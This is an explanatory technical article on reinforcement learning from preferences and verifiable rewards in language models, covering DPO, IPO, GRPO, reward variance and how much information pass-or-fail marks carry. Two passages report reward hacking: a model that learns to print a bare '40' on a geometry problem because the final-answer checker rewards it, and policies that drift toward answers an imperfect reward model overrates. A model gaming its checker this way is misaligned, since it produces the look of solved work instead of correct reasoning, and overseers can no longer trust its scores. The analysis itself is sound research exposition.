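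Even for ordinary noise, the learner needs a reasonable value of b. If it assumes b = 10 and the rater slips once on a pair with d = 1, it will treat that reply as favoring the wrong order by a factor of 22,000. If it assumes b = 1, the factor is only 2.7. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating consistency does more harm than underestimating it. They suggest measuring b by asking people to give feedback according to a reward function the learner already knows. In their simulations, 20 such answers let the learner do nearly as well as if it had known b exactly.

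### The shape of the noise

Inferring strength from slips requires getting the whole relationship between the gap and the slip rate right, not just b. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their result for noisy comparisons relies heavily on that relationship. If a rater presses the wrong button 5% of the time regardless of the answers, the errors carry no information about strength.

Suppose a rater picks the better answer 90% of the time in one comparison and 99.99% of the time in another. By the formula above, the gap in the second comparison is 4.2 times as large. If the noise follows a bell curve instead, it is 2.9 times as large. The two models differ more as raters become more consistent, because the estimated gap then depends on rarer errors.

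Lopsided noise can make even the order wrong. Suppose a person momentarily values A above B by 1 in four cases out of five, and B above A by 9 in the fifth. This person picks A 80% of the time but on average values B more, by 1. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) explain that, in general, we can infer nothing about preferences from choices without some assumption about the noise, which nobody can observe directly.

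Choice frequencies can refute the Bradley-Terry form. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula requires A to beat C 88% of the time, because the gaps between scores must add up. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, use this requirement to measure how far preferences depart from any set of scores. A larger network can't remove the departure, since no scores would fit. The measure needs probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so it doesn't apply to a rater who never errs.

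### Direct preference optimisation without disagreement

Ghosal and colleagues argue that if a person never errs, the true reward function fits their choices best, whatever consistency the learner assumes. This overlooks the strength of the person's preferences. Doubling all the rewards makes a faultless rater's choices more probable, so unless something limits the size of the rewards, the best-fitting gap between two options' rewards is infinite.

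Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has this problem. It is one of the direct alignment algorithms, and it uses the change in an answer's probability as the answer's score:

score = τ × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model)

The reference model is usually the policy before this training, and τ controls how closely the policy stays to it. Training minimises the same loss as for a reward model, with these scores in place of the reward model's. Wills and colleagues show that the ideal gap is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a rater prefers A.

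Suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often and τ = 1. If the rater prefers A 90% of the time, the ideal policy produces A nine times as often as B, and at 99% it produces A 99 times as often. At 100% it never produces B. Raising τ to 2 strengthens the pull towards the reference model and reduces the first two ratios to 3 and about 10, but at 100% the policy still never produces B. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) also concludes that with deterministic preferences the policy overfits however strong that pull is. This happens even if A is only marginally better.

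This can happen with noisy raters too, because a comparison judged by only one person looks unanimous. In practice, the gap is limited because training stops after a finite time and the network has to fit many comparisons at once. A separate reward model can also limit it. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), removing the reward model takes away an important source of regularisation.

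In 2023, Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed an alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO). They start from a general objective that rewards a policy for some function of the probability that its answers win comparisons, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. With the function log(p/(1 − p)), the objective has the same solution as DPO under the Bradley-Terry model. The function grows without limit as p approaches 1, so it can outweigh any penalty. IPO uses p itself, which never exceeds 1. For a single comparison, the resulting loss is

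(h − 1/(2τ))²

where h is the log of the factor by which training has raised the odds of the preferred answer against the other. At τ = 0.1 the target is h = 5, a factor of about 148, and going further increases the loss. If only 90% of replies favour A, the targets partly cancel and the best h is 4.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, mentions a small synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. But IPO doesn't recover the strength of a preference. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO sets the same target for every pair, which is too high where the preferred answer is barely better and too low where it is much better. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) states IPO's underlying objective, which scores an answer by its average chance of beating alternatives from a fixed distribution.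 With a rater who never errs, this score is the fraction of alternatives that the answer beats, so it measures rank and changes if the developers sample different alternatives.

IPO also controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that both answers could become much less probable while this ratio stays the same, and the policy could then move far from the reference model. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) chose the IPO loss because its preferences were deterministic, and added a standard fine-tuning term. Such a term rewards the policy for producing the preferred text itself, so it should reduce this risk.

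### Response times

People usually take longer over close decisions than over easy ones, so response times can reveal how strong a preference is even when the rater's choices never vary. If a rater picks C over A slowly and C over B quickly, C is probably closer in value to A than to B, so the rater should prefer A to B. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues extend this reasoning to noisy choices. They assume that larger gaps in value produce faster replies, but they don't need to know the exact relationship. Response times can also reveal the lopsided noise described above. The person who occasionally values B much more than A will choose B unusually fast, which gives the learner a reason not to trust the 80% majority for A.

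*ResponseRank* applies the idea to reward models. Some people read faster than others, so it compares response times only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one rater. It ranks these from fastest to slowest and adds an artificial comparison with a gap of zero at the end. Training then maximizes the probability of this ranking, treating it as a series of choices in which comparisons with larger predicted gaps are more likely to come first. For example, if two comparisons have predicted gaps of 2 and 1, the observed ranking has a probability of 0.49 if the faster one has the larger gap and 0.22 if it has the smaller. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

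In tests on artificial data, *ResponseRank* needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match a standard reward model. The tests included a condition with no noise in either choices or response times. A control that shuffled the response times confirmed that the improvement came from the information in them. The method recovers relative strength but not its scale, since multiplying all the gaps by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

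The response times in these tests were simulated. For language models, *ResponseRank* instead used agreement between raters as the signal of strength, but agreement would be constant if no rater ever erred and all had the same preferences. Real response times would avoid that problem, but with long answers they may depend more on the amount of text than on the difficulty of the choice.

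## Answers that all receive the same score

Suppose the rater is a fixed program or reward model, so anyone who knows its scoring rule can predict every score exactly. A policy can still learn from these scores, and a short derivation shows when it can't.

### The policy gradient

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to a prompt, and R(y) for that answer's score. The average score is the sum of π(y) R(y) over all possible answers. Training moves the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the network, in the direction that raises this average fastest. This direction is the gradient, written ∇. The scoring rule doesn't depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities change:

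∇(average score) = Σ R(y) ∇π(y)

A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to compute this sum. But by the chain rule, ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), and substituting this turns the sum into an average over answers that the policy itself produces:

∇(average score) = E[R ∇log π]

Sampling can estimate such an average. The policy writes an answer, the checker scores it, and the update raises the answer's log-probability in proportion to its score.

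Now subtract a number b, the baseline, from every score. This changes the average by −b E[∇log π], which is zero:

E[∇log π] = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. So for any b that doesn't depend on the sampled answer,

∇(average score) = E[(R − b) ∇log π]

If b is the expected score for the prompt, R − b is the advantage.

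The baseline matters because training uses noisy samples. Suppose a single parameter sets the odds between a right and a wrong answer, the policy is right half the time, and a grader gives 11 to right answers and 10 to wrong ones. Without a baseline, a right answer pushes the parameter up by 5.5 and a wrong one pushes it down by 5. The average push is +0.25, but it takes many samples to detect. With a baseline of 10.5, either answer pushes the parameter up by exactly 0.25. If the grader gives 10 to everything, the average push is zero with or without a baseline, but without one, each sample still moves the parameter up or down by 5.

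A baseline also changes which outcomes the policy learns from. If the policy passes 90% of the time and the marks are 1 and 0, the average push is 0.09 with or without a baseline. All of that push comes from passes when there is no baseline, but 90% of it comes from failures when the baseline is 0.9.

The formula does not depend on whether anyone can predict R. A checker with predictable marks teaches the policy as well as an unpredictable one, provided that the policy's answers receive different scores. In the example with marks of 1 and 0, the gradient and the reward variance are both p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. More generally, the gradient is the covariance between the score and ∇log π, so it can't be larger than the standard deviation of the score times the typical size of ∇log π. It is therefore zero when all the answers receive the same score.

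If developers trained a network to predict the score from the finished answer and used its prediction as the baseline, a perfect network would make every advantage zero, even for answers with very different scores, and the policy would stop learning. The proof rules this out by requiring that the baseline, b, not depend on the answer, though it may depend on the prompt.

### Group-relative training

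Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from the policy's other answers to the same prompt. Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, set out the procedure, which has five steps:

1. The policy writes a group of G answers to one prompt. Eight is a common number.
2. The checker or reward model gives each answer a reward r.
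3. The algorithm computes the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and gives each answer the advantage A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation + δ), where δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, in proportion to A. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set range in one round.
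5. A penalty pulls the policy towards a reference model. It is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

If six of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass has an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. If only one passes, it gets +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each.

The group mean includes each answer's own reward, so the baseline depends on the answer. This is harmless because it shrinks the expected update without changing its direction. The difference between r and the group mean is (G − 1)/G times the difference between r and the mean of the other answers, so in a group of eight the expected update is seven eighths as large. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants that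 skip the division by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean, and RLOO subtracts the mean of the other answers, so RLOO's baseline doesn't depend on the answer, as the proof requires.

If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero, whether they all passed, all failed or all got seven out of ten. The prompt then contributes no reward-driven update, though other prompts in the same batch may still change the policy.

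The KL penalty doesn't depend on the rewards, so it still applies when all the rewards are equal. Once training has moved the policy away from the reference model, a long run of zero-variance groups would gradually undo what the policy had learned. Some developers drop the penalty, including Nguyen and colleagues, who argue that it guards against errors in a reward model, which a rule-based checker doesn't have. Without the penalty, a zero-variance group has no effect.

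### How often groups have no variance

If the policy passes with probability p and its answers are independent, the chance that all G of them get the same mark is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.3% | almost 0% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
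| 0.999 or 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

As training raises the pass rate on a prompt from 0.5 to 0.99, the share of eight-answer groups that the policy can learn from therefore falls from 99% to 8%. The policy still fails 1% of the time and could improve, but on average only one group in 13 contains a failure. Each of the other 12 takes just as much compute to generate. Jiang and colleagues found that generating answers took at least half of total training time for a small model.

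*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested what happens when a policy trains only on such prompts. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, answer problems from the MATH collection 512 times each, and picked out 190 that it had either always solved or always failed. When they trained it on these with GRPO, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates. The researchers concluded that such problems hold the policy in place and don't improve it.

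This follows from the algebra, so the experiment mainly checks that nothing else in the training software was teaching the model. Even 512 identical marks don't prove that the reward is perfectly uniform, because a policy that fails once in 500 attempts has a 36% chance of passing 512 in a row. But at that failure rate, fewer than 2% of groups of eight would contain mixed marks.

The same researchers also trained models on subsets of MATH. Training on problems that the 1.5B model had solved at least once in eight attempts raised its average score on five mathematics tests from 30.9 to 38.1, slightly above the 37.6 it reached with the whole collection. Training on problems it had failed in all eight attempts raised the average only to 31.9. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training on the failed problems lowered the average from 36.1 to 35.5, while training on the solved ones raised it to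 47.6. A third model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, did not improve with any subset.

### Spending less on groups without variance

The most direct remedy is to discard these groups and sample others. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, draws more prompts than it needs, has the policy answer all of them, and trains only on groups with mixed rewards. This fills every batch with useful groups, but generating the discarded answers still takes time. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DAPO spent 192 seconds per training step generating answers, compared with 104 for GRPO.

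Their own method, DEPO, tries to predict which prompts are worth answering. A small language model reads the question and estimates the policy's pass rate, and DEPO keeps only prompts with estimates between 0.2 and 0.8. The estimator learns from the pass rates that training produces anyway, and DEPO starts filtering only after the first 100 steps. When all eight answers to a prompt pass, the policy has no advantage to learn from, but the estimator still learns that the prompt is easy.

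DEPO discarded about 41% of prompts, and many of them would have been informative. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.85 falls outside the range, yet a group of eight answers to it would have mixed scores 73% of the time. Zhao and colleagues say the range is a rule of thumb for noisy estimates, and they found that filtering more aggressively reduced accuracy. A discarded prompt also yields no new pass rate, so the estimator can correct a mistake about it only by learning from similar questions.

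Other methods keep all the prompts but vary the number of answers. In Jiang and colleagues' method, VIGOR, the policy first answers every prompt twice. The half of the prompts with the highest reward variance get four more answers each, the top half of those get eight more, and the top half of those get 16 more. Prompts end up with between two and 30 answers, with an average of eight. The early variance estimates are crude, since two answers to a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 get the same score half the time. About 20% of the answers in each update still came from groups in which every answer received the same score.

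Nguyen and colleagues' method, VIP, sets the number of answers for each prompt before any are generated. It predicts each prompt's pass rate from past results on similar prompts and divides up the answers to minimise the noise in the update. For RLOO, they calculate that the noise from a prompt with n answers is proportional to p(1 − p)/(n − 1), assuming that an answer's score is unrelated to the size of its gradient. The total noise is lowest when n − 1 is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). A prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 should then get about five times as many answers beyond the first as one with a pass rate of 0.99, leaving aside the limits that VIP sets on n. So prompts with intermediate pass rates should get more answers, both because their gradients can be larger and because those gradients are noisier to estimate.

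RL-ZVP, a method by Le and colleagues, is designed to use the groups that other methods avoid. It replaces the zero advantages in these groups with token-level rewards based on entropy, here the policy's uncertainty about which token to write next. This requires no additional answers. But eight identical scores contain no evidence about which tokens were good, so the method relies on the assumption that uncertain tokens should be treated differently from the rest.

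| Method | Added cost compared with the baseline | Average score, baseline → method | Policy and test | Who ran the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 71% more GPU-hours | 37.9 → 39.8 | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, five mathematics tests | Zhao and colleagues |
| DEPO | 0.4% more GPU-hours | 37.9 → 39.4 | the same | Zhao and colleagues |
| VIGOR | almost none | 36.6 → 37.9 | Qwen2.5-3B, six mathematics tests | Jiang and colleagues |
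| RL-ZVP | almost none | 36.6 → 37.3 | the same | Jiang and colleagues |
| VIP with Dr. GRPO | about 1% more time | 7.9 → 9.2 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| VIP with RLOO | about 1% more time | 3.4 → 9.7 | the same | Nguyen and colleagues |

Each of the three teams that ran these comparisons was promoting its own method, and most of the gains are small. DAPO also changes GRPO in other ways. When Zhao and colleagues kept those changes but replaced the resampling with their estimator, training took 530 GPU-hours instead of DAPO's 905 and the score was 40.3, so resampling isn't necessary for DAPO's results. DEPO's gains on a 7B model ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 points, and were smallest on the dataset with the fewest prompts at the extremes.

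RL-ZVP beat GRPO on two of Jiang and colleagues' four models and did slightly worse on the other two. VIGOR beat GRPO on all four, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. VIGOR's speed is more impressive than its final scores. It reached a target accuracy on the 3B model with 2.3 times fewer answers than GRPO, and on programming problems it matched GRPO's final result with 1.49 times fewer.

VIP's results are uneven. On the 2025 problems from the AIME, a school mathematics competition, VIP lowered the average score of the 1.5B model trained with Dr. GRPO from 7.6 to 6.1. With RLOO on a 7B model, the share of those problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 45% to 34%. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points.

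### When every answer fails

Most of these methods save computation by avoiding prompts that the policy always fails, but they don't teach the policy to solve those prompts. If the policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of containing a success.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this problem with a path-finding task. A graph has ten branches of ten nodes each, all starting from the same centre, and the model must write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded. Its success rate stayed at zero when trained with plain Dr. GRPO and with each of three methods meant to help when successes are rare. All four methods worked on an easier version with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before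 training.

Two of the methods reward intermediate steps, but these rewards can still fail to distinguish between failed answers. VinePPO, for example, estimates the chance of success before and after each step by having the policy finish the answer several times from each point. The step's advantage is the change in that estimate. If every attempt fails from both points, both estimates are 0, so the advantage is also 0 and the intermediate rewards are as uniform as the final one.

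The other, Rewarding Progress, can use a different model to estimate the chances of success. Prakash and Buvanesh tried one model that solved the hard task about 65% of the time and another that solved it about 85%. About half of all steps had non-zero advantages with the first model, and 60% with the second. The policy still never solved the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. The researchers suspect that the two models were too unlike the policy. So a policy needs differences in reward to learn, but they don't guarantee that it learns the right thing.

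Adding easier problems did work when they had five branches of five nodes. With these as half the training problems, plain Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard ones as well. Problems with two branches of five nodes didn't help, because the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. Problems with five branches of two nodes didn't help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a single entry. In both cases the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5, since the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. A mixture of all four kinds also worked, so developers may not need to know in advance which problems are suitable.

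Prakash and Buvanesh tested one small model on one artificial task, and wrote their own versions of several of the methods. They deliberately excluded the obvious alternative, training the model on worked solutions first. That training gives the model some chance of success before reinforcement learning begins, but somebody has to supply the solutions.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

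A reward model can give every answer a slightly different score, so exact ties are rare. But the differences may be tiny. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how this affects training. They define the reward variance for a prompt as

Var(R) = E[(R − E[R])²]

where the average is over answers from the current policy. It is also half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers, so it measures how well the reward model separates the answers that the policy is likely to give.

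Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly, so it depends only on order. Suppose a reward model gives gibberish a score of 0 and three sensible answers, from worst to best, scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. Its accuracy is perfect, but if the policy never writes gibberish and produces the other three equally often, the reward variance is only 0.00007. A second reward model gives the same three answers 0, 1 and 0.9. It ranks the best two in the wrong order, but its reward variance is 0.20, about 3,000 times as high. The policy will quickly learn to avoid the worst answer if it is trained with the second model, but will barely change if it is trained with the first.

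Razin and colleagues prove a limit on the speed of learning. Take any prompt and any measure of quality, including the true one. The time until the policy's average quality on that prompt has risen by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, with the variance measured at the start of training. The constant of proportionality depends on the size of the improvement, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. A low variance makes the initial gradient small, as the covariance argument above shows. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot grow fast once training begins.

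By this formula, cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the minimum time tenfold, but the actual delay can be much longer. For the policy with one parameter and two possible answers, shrinking the gap between the two scores by a factor of 10 cuts the variance by a factor of 100. The minimum time then rises 4.6-fold, while the actual time rises tenfold. The delay is even worse when successes are rare. With scores of 1 and 0, this policy takes about nine times as long to reach a 50% pass rate when it starts at 0.1% as when it starts at 1%.

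A second theorem uses a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer. For any such starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes improvement take arbitrarily long, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate model gives a high score to one good answer and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. The policy moves towards that good answer at a speed that depends on how likely it was to give it at the start.

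This doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, since Razin and colleagues show that at almost any level of accuracy, a policy learns quickly from some reward models and slowly from others. How useful the order of the scores is on its own also depends on how developers use them. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes several answers and the system returns the one with the highest score, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however small the differences between its scores.

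To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several sources of reward. An existing reward model called ArmoRM stood in for the true human preferences. They trained five new reward models on its judgements, varying the share of training prompts whose answers came from the policy itself. They also built a perfectly accurate but flattened model by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table leaves out two of the five trained models, whose figures lie between those of their neighbours in nearly every column.

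| Source of reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model trained on the dataset's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

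The flattened model improved the policy significantly more slowly than the less accurate reward models did, even as measured by ArmoRM's score. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the trained reward models raised the policy's ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM directly, though this advantage was temporary. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true score levels off sooner and may fall, as the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly.

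Across the six reward models (the five trained ones and the flattened one), reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the first-pass gain in the reward used for training, and 0.83 with the gain in ArmoRM's score. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the ArmoRM gain. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the ArmoRM gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

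The comparison covers only six reward models, and the negative correlation for accuracy is due to the flattened model. The researchers built that model to have low variance. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together, so only the flattened model provides evidence about which of the two matters.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train policies with up to 3 billion. The best reward model differed across policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the gains in true quality were not the largest. A developer can't determine which reward model will suit a particular policy from a public ranking by accuracy.

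### Rescaling the rewards

Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the gradient by c and the variance by c², so a change of units alone can raise a low variance and make any reward model appear to be a better teacher. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. When there is a KL penalty, multiplying the rewards by c also shifts the balance between reward and penalty in the same way as dividing the penalty by c. The policy then learns faster partly because it is freer to move away from the reference model.

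A single multiplier for all prompts can't fully fix the reward model that used most of its range on gibberish. Multiplying by 50 would spread out the scores of sensible answers, but it would also give any gibberish that appeared a very large penalty. GRPO instead divides by each group's standard deviation, so the scaling adapts to the prompt. A group with scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 gets advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, the same as a group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.

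The division also magnifies noise. Suppose a reward model's scores contain errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. On one prompt, the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the errors make up 0.2% of the variance in the scores. On another prompt, true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.005, and the errors make up 80%. Without the division, the advantages on the second prompt would be about 18 times smaller than on the first, and the errors would do little damage. After the division, the advantages on both prompts are equally large. In the extreme case where all the answers are equally good, the division turns pure error into full-sized advantages. Random errors average out over many updates, but if the reward model consistently scores some turn of phrase slightly too high, the policy will learn to use it.

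With pass-or-fail marks, the division gives extra weight to lopsided groups. If one answer in eight passes, the absolute values of the group's advantages add up to 66% of the total for an evenly split group, compared with 44% without the division. The extra weight is useful if the single pass is a real solution to a hard problem, but the pass may be an accident. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes a geometry problem on which the model sometimes received full marks for writing "40" with no reasoning. After 58 training steps on this one problem, the average length of its answers fell from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 65% to 48%. Rule-based checkers can therefore be exploited too, contrary to the usual argument for dropping the KL penalty. All the training runs used GRPO, so they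 don't show how much of the collapse was due to the division and how much to a checker that looks only at the final answer.

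## One pass-or-fail mark after a long answer

When a checker grades only the final answer, the model gets one mark for what may be thousands of tokens of reasoning. In pretraining, the stage before any feedback, a language model learns to predict existing text and gets a correction at every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that moving from pretraining to training on final-answer marks cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

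### A mark compared with a label

Suppose the correct answer is a single token, which the model produces with probability p. In pretraining, the model receives the correct token, which has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. In reinforcement learning, it receives only a mark for whether its own token was right, which carries at most H(p) bits.

| Pass rate | Surprise of the correct label (bits) | Entropy of a pass-or-fail mark (bits) |
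|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, the label has about 870 times as many bits as the mark. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes a similar amount of computing, a policy that starts from nothing will spend most of its training in the upper rows.

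If a question has only one correct answer, a mark can't be expected to carry more information about that answer than the label does, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the mark for every attempt. The last row seems to show marks becoming more informative than labels once the pass rate is above one half, but this is because the label column gives the surprise of one outcome and the mark column gives an average over two.

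The two columns are directly comparable when the learner considers 1,000 answers equally likely. The label then identifies the correct answer, which takes about 10 bits, while most marks rule out only one answer. A learner that remembered every rejected answer would need about 500 guesses on average. A policy trained by policy gradient doesn't remember them, so at this pass rate it needs about 1,000 attempts to get its first pass.

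### Bits per token

The gap grows with the length of the answer. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a token of text can carry at most that much. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that this falls to about 11 bits once a model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 bits for most of pretraining. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and a later version used 23,000. One mark at the end of an answer that long gives the policy less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, which is less than a 30,000th of the pretraining figure. For tasks that take a million tokens, pretraining provides about 3 million times as much information per token.

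As a check, the Initiative compares the size of GPT-4 with its training data. It assumes that GPT-4 has 10¹² parameters, which take up about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens. That gives about 3 bits of storage per token if all the storage is usable. However, *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, cites evidence that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have stored only 0.2 bits per token, still 2,000 times the most that a pass-or-fail mark could provide per token over a 10,000-token answer.

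The surprise of a token also overstates what it can teach. Some of the surprise is noise, like the name that follows "my sister is called". Some is information that doesn't matter for the task. The Initiative's example is the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Still, 10,000 tokens at 3 bits each contain 30,000 bits, so the text would teach as much as a pass-or-fail mark even if only one bit in 30,000 were useful. The useful share may well be that small for random web pages when the task is a hard mathematics problem, but this is unlikely for a worked solution to that problem.

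Developers can also give partial credit. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though the Initiative doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

### Why the limit doesn't depend on the size of the model

Thinking Machines Lab proves the limit for policy-gradient training. The update from one answer is the advantage multiplied by ∇log π, and anyone with the answer and the policy's parameters can compute ∇log π without any feedback. So whatever the update reveals about an unknown scoring rule must come through the advantage:

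information about the rule in one update ≤ H(advantage) ≤ log₂ B

Here B is the number of values the advantage can take. With a pass-or-fail mark and a fixed baseline, B is 2 and the limit is 1 bit, no matter how long the answer is or how large the network is. If the policy never passes, the advantage is always the same and the limit is zero.

The proof assumes that the answer contains no information about the scoring rule. This is reasonable for a model that writes a solution in one go, but a programming agent may run tests and read the error messages while it works. What it writes next depends on the tests, so the direction of the update can carry information about them as well. The limit also applies only to policy gradients. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a method that trains the model to predict what it observes could extract much more information from each attempt.

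### Very small adapters

If marks supply so few bits, a policy should need few adjustable parameters to store what it learns from them. Thinking Machines Lab tested this prediction with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the network's weight matrices and adds to each the product of two thin, trainable matrices. The rank sets how thin they are, and the minimum is 1.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training the full network, within the noise. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the marks carried at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, enough to store about 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. Small adapters also kept up with full training for Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath,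 a larger and harder collection of problems. In supervised training on large datasets, however, low-rank adapters fell behind, and did so sooner at lower ranks.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that far fewer than three million parameters were needed. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses fixed random matrices to turn a short list of trainable numbers into changes throughout the network. All the layers can share the same list, so it can be as short as one number. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO and compared this with supervised training on written solutions.

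| Trained parameters | GSM8K accuracy after reinforcement learning | GSM8K accuracy after supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The untrained model's score is 76% in the discussion of these results but 88.2% in a separate table that takes its baselines from earlier work. The two figures probably come from different test set-ups, since training a single parameter raised accuracy by 4 points and still left it well below 88.2%. If the set-up alone can change the score by 12 points, much of the 15-point gain from training 13 parameters may come from the model adapting to the prompt or answer format.

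This objection applies less to results on harder problems. After training on the hardest part of a MATH-based collection, the model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 parameters, 53.2 with 196 and 55.2 with full training. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from full training. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

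### Why adapter size doesn't measure the information in feedback

The final update has thirteen parameters of 16 bits each, so it contains at most 208 bits of information, given the original model and the fixed matrices. That limit doesn't measure how much information the marks supplied. The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems with four answers each, three times over, which makes 90,000 marks. They could have carried up to 90,000 bits, and if they did, at least 99.7% of that information didn't end up in the update.

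A small update may also be enough because the model already has the skill. Morris and colleagues suggest that the network already contains the knowledge needed for GSM8K and that training changes the style of its answers, for instance by making them longer. Such a change takes few bits to describe, whatever kind of feedback leads to it.

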